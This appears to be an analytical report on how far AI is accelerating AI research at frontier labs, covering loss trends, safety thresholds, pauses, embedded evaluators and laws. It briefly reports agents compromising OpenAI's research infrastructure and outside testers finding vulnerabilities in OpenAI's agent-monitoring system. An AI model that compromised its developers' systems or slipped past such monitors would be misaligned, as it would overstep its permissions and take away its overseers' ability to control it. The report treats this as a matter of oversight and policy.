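Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI assistance or with no AI assistance and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that AI had reached that level by this definition.

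### The record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has also published how well its base models predict text they never trained on, measured by log-perplexity, or loss per token. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR analysed the results for 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

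Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A fall of 0.022 in the loss cuts perplexity by 2%, and a fall of 0.156 cuts it by 14%. The change is surprising because, under ordinary scaling laws, each further improvement takes a larger multiple of computing power, so expanding computing power steadily should bring smaller gains each year.

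This loss record reflects training code more directly than benchmark scores do, because post-training doesn't affect it. But the loss also depends on how much computing power and data a company uses. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this view, the sudden fall in loss came from delayed human work and a backlog of unused computing power. This is a good explanation because the timing matches the bend in METR's graph and OpenAI has published nothing that would rule it out.

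The capability indexes do not show the same break. In a December 5 note, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. If so, a model that reasons well at length may keep up on benchmarks with one that predicts text better.

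OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain in capability came from reinforcement learning.

METR's general capability update from November, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Both trends affect the estimates in this section. As benchmarks saturate, METR has to rely more on internal data that companies may refuse to publish.

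### Which figures concern training code?

Only one of the companies' figures comes from a test devoted to training code, in which Anthropic asks each new model to make a training program run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed-up rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

A speed-up of that size is possible only when the starting program is slow. Production code has much less waste. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The test also measures only how fast the program runs, so a better optimiser or architecture would not improve the score unless it also ran faster.

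| Figure | What it measures | Connection to training code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 times faster | Speed of a test program | Direct, but covers only running speed |
| METR: loss falling 7.1 times as fast | Quality of OpenAI's base models | Close, but includes extra computing power and data |
| METR: 1.9 times faster progress | Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | Includes pretraining and post-training |
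| Anthropic: Claude led 26% | Research and development as a whole | Training code is an unknown part |
| OpenAI: 46% completed unaided | Research tasks of two to four hours | Some tasks concern training, others serving or analysis |
| Anthropic: over 90% of code | All code contributions | Mostly a measure of coding in general |

### What could limit the gain?

Forecasters disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier that year, he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

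The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work.

The disagreement is largely about three possible limits, the first of which is computing power. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Agents can write many more experiments than a company has processors to run, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

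Better research can reduce the computing power that each discovery needs, though. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts using less than half as much compute. Agents can also test ideas on small models first, but some settings that work on small models fail on large ones, so a company still needs expensive runs to confirm them.

Time is harder to save. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for a company's largest training runs. Suppose a new generation of model takes eight months of research followed by a four-month run. If agents make the research four times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to 6:

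8 ÷ 4 + 4 = 6

That doubles the pace. To move five times as fast, the company would have to finish the whole cycle in 2.4 months. Faster coding alone would not be enough, because the training run by itself takes longer than that. The company could overlap the two stages, train on more processors for a shorter time, or get more of its progress from post-training.

Judgement may be the hardest of the three to forecast. InnovationEval found that agents still struggle to invent training methods, and METR's interviews suggest that agents used at Anthropic have the same weakness. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working entirely by itself was not yet producing major advances in the parts of training that matter most, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If agents learn to choose good experiments, developers will get more from the same computing power and time.

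The evidence points to further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it in that period. Beyond that, the case for a slower path is stronger than the rapid growth in agent use might suggest, because success at assigned tasks is little evidence that agents can choose the right ones. Mathematics is a weaker guide to AI research than it may appear, because mathematicians don't have to wait months for a training run to test an idea.

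### Anthropic's threshold and METR's warning

Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which a model would reach if it could help compress two years of average progress into one. The policy measured progress in effective compute, which counts both extra processors and better training methods. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one meant roughly 1,000-fold growth (35²).

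In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version of that report gave a less certain estimate. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found an overall factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

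METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The figures do not establish whether they had. METR's interval for the pace of progress runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold's factor of two. METR also compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whereas the August report compared it with the pace Anthropic would have managed without AI. In the earlier calculation, the same numbers give 2 on the first comparison and 1.7 on the second. A useful threshold has to specify which comparison to use and what the company will do when the result is uncertain.

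METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous report more sharply in its May review. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

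The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires stronger security for models at that level.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keep that up for several months. OpenAI promises to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The fivefold speed-up is much larger than the twofold speed-up Anthropic uses as its threshold.

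Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from automation. The first level is reached when AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past, and the February 2025 version gave a doubling as an example. The second level is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Since September 2025, the company has promised safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models that reach these levels. Reviewing internal use matters because a model can speed up research even if it is never sold.

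These thresholds share two weaknesses. Each company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, though it benefits from faster research, and it can rewrite its framework later. The measurements can also lag behind events. OpenAI's test requires a fivefold speedup to last several months, and by then the company would have gone through several generations of models.

### Pauses and pacing

In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the software service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

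OpenAI tightened controls again in August because its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had used about a quarter of the processors in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. A restriction on one model can therefore shift research to other models without slowing it much.

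OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November, he proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Anthropic responded with its own loss data and some objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Companies under a loss limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. They could also improve their training methods while they waited, then advance faster when the limit rose. GPT-4o and o3 are good evidence for the first objection, since a limit on loss alone would have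 treated them the same.

Anthropic's position on acting alone has changed during the year. Tom's Hardware reported that the company would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier did the same in a way it could verify. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for others. Smaller research projects continued.

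Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait gives safety staff time to look for problems first. Its timing is sensible because a model can start to affect its successor as soon as researchers get access to it.

The direct loss of progress is small. If a new model would make research 10% faster than the old one does, a 14-day wait loses about 1.4 days of progress. If it would double the speed, the loss is 14 days. The AI Futures Project (2026) modelled the longer delay to pretraining and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. These measures are therefore more valuable for the checks a company can make in the meantime than for the delay itself.

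### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have started letting outsiders work inside them. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' and compared them to bank examiners stationed permanently at a bank. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

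Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities that matter for research agents in the version in use up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

Such access still depends on the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. Neither company's arrangement gives the assessor a legal right of access, which would put it in a stronger position.

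### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months.

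The public learns little from those summaries because SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a new model available to others. The law doesn't require them to measure how much AI speeds up their research, and it sets no level of acceleration at which they must stop.

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities signatories should consider when looking for serious risks. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

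The information required under that last duty is closer to what outsiders need to know about research agents than anything in SB 53. But it goes in a report that a company submits when it puts a model on the market, so the company might never have to report on a model it keeps for internal research. The report goes to the AI Office, and the company publishes at most a summary. The code doesn't call for a figure comparable to METR's 1.9 or Anthropic's 26%, and it lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

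The laws' thresholds for training compute leave another gap. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Mirendil's upper limit for pretraining its base model was $10 million, which would buy 5 million processor-hours at $2 each. If each processor performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. A small company that uses agents to train a capable model could therefore fall outside the main duties of both laws.

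In its September post, OpenAI argued for a law that would go further and require companies to track and publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Until such a law exists, companies can choose which measures to publish and stop publishing any that become inconvenient.
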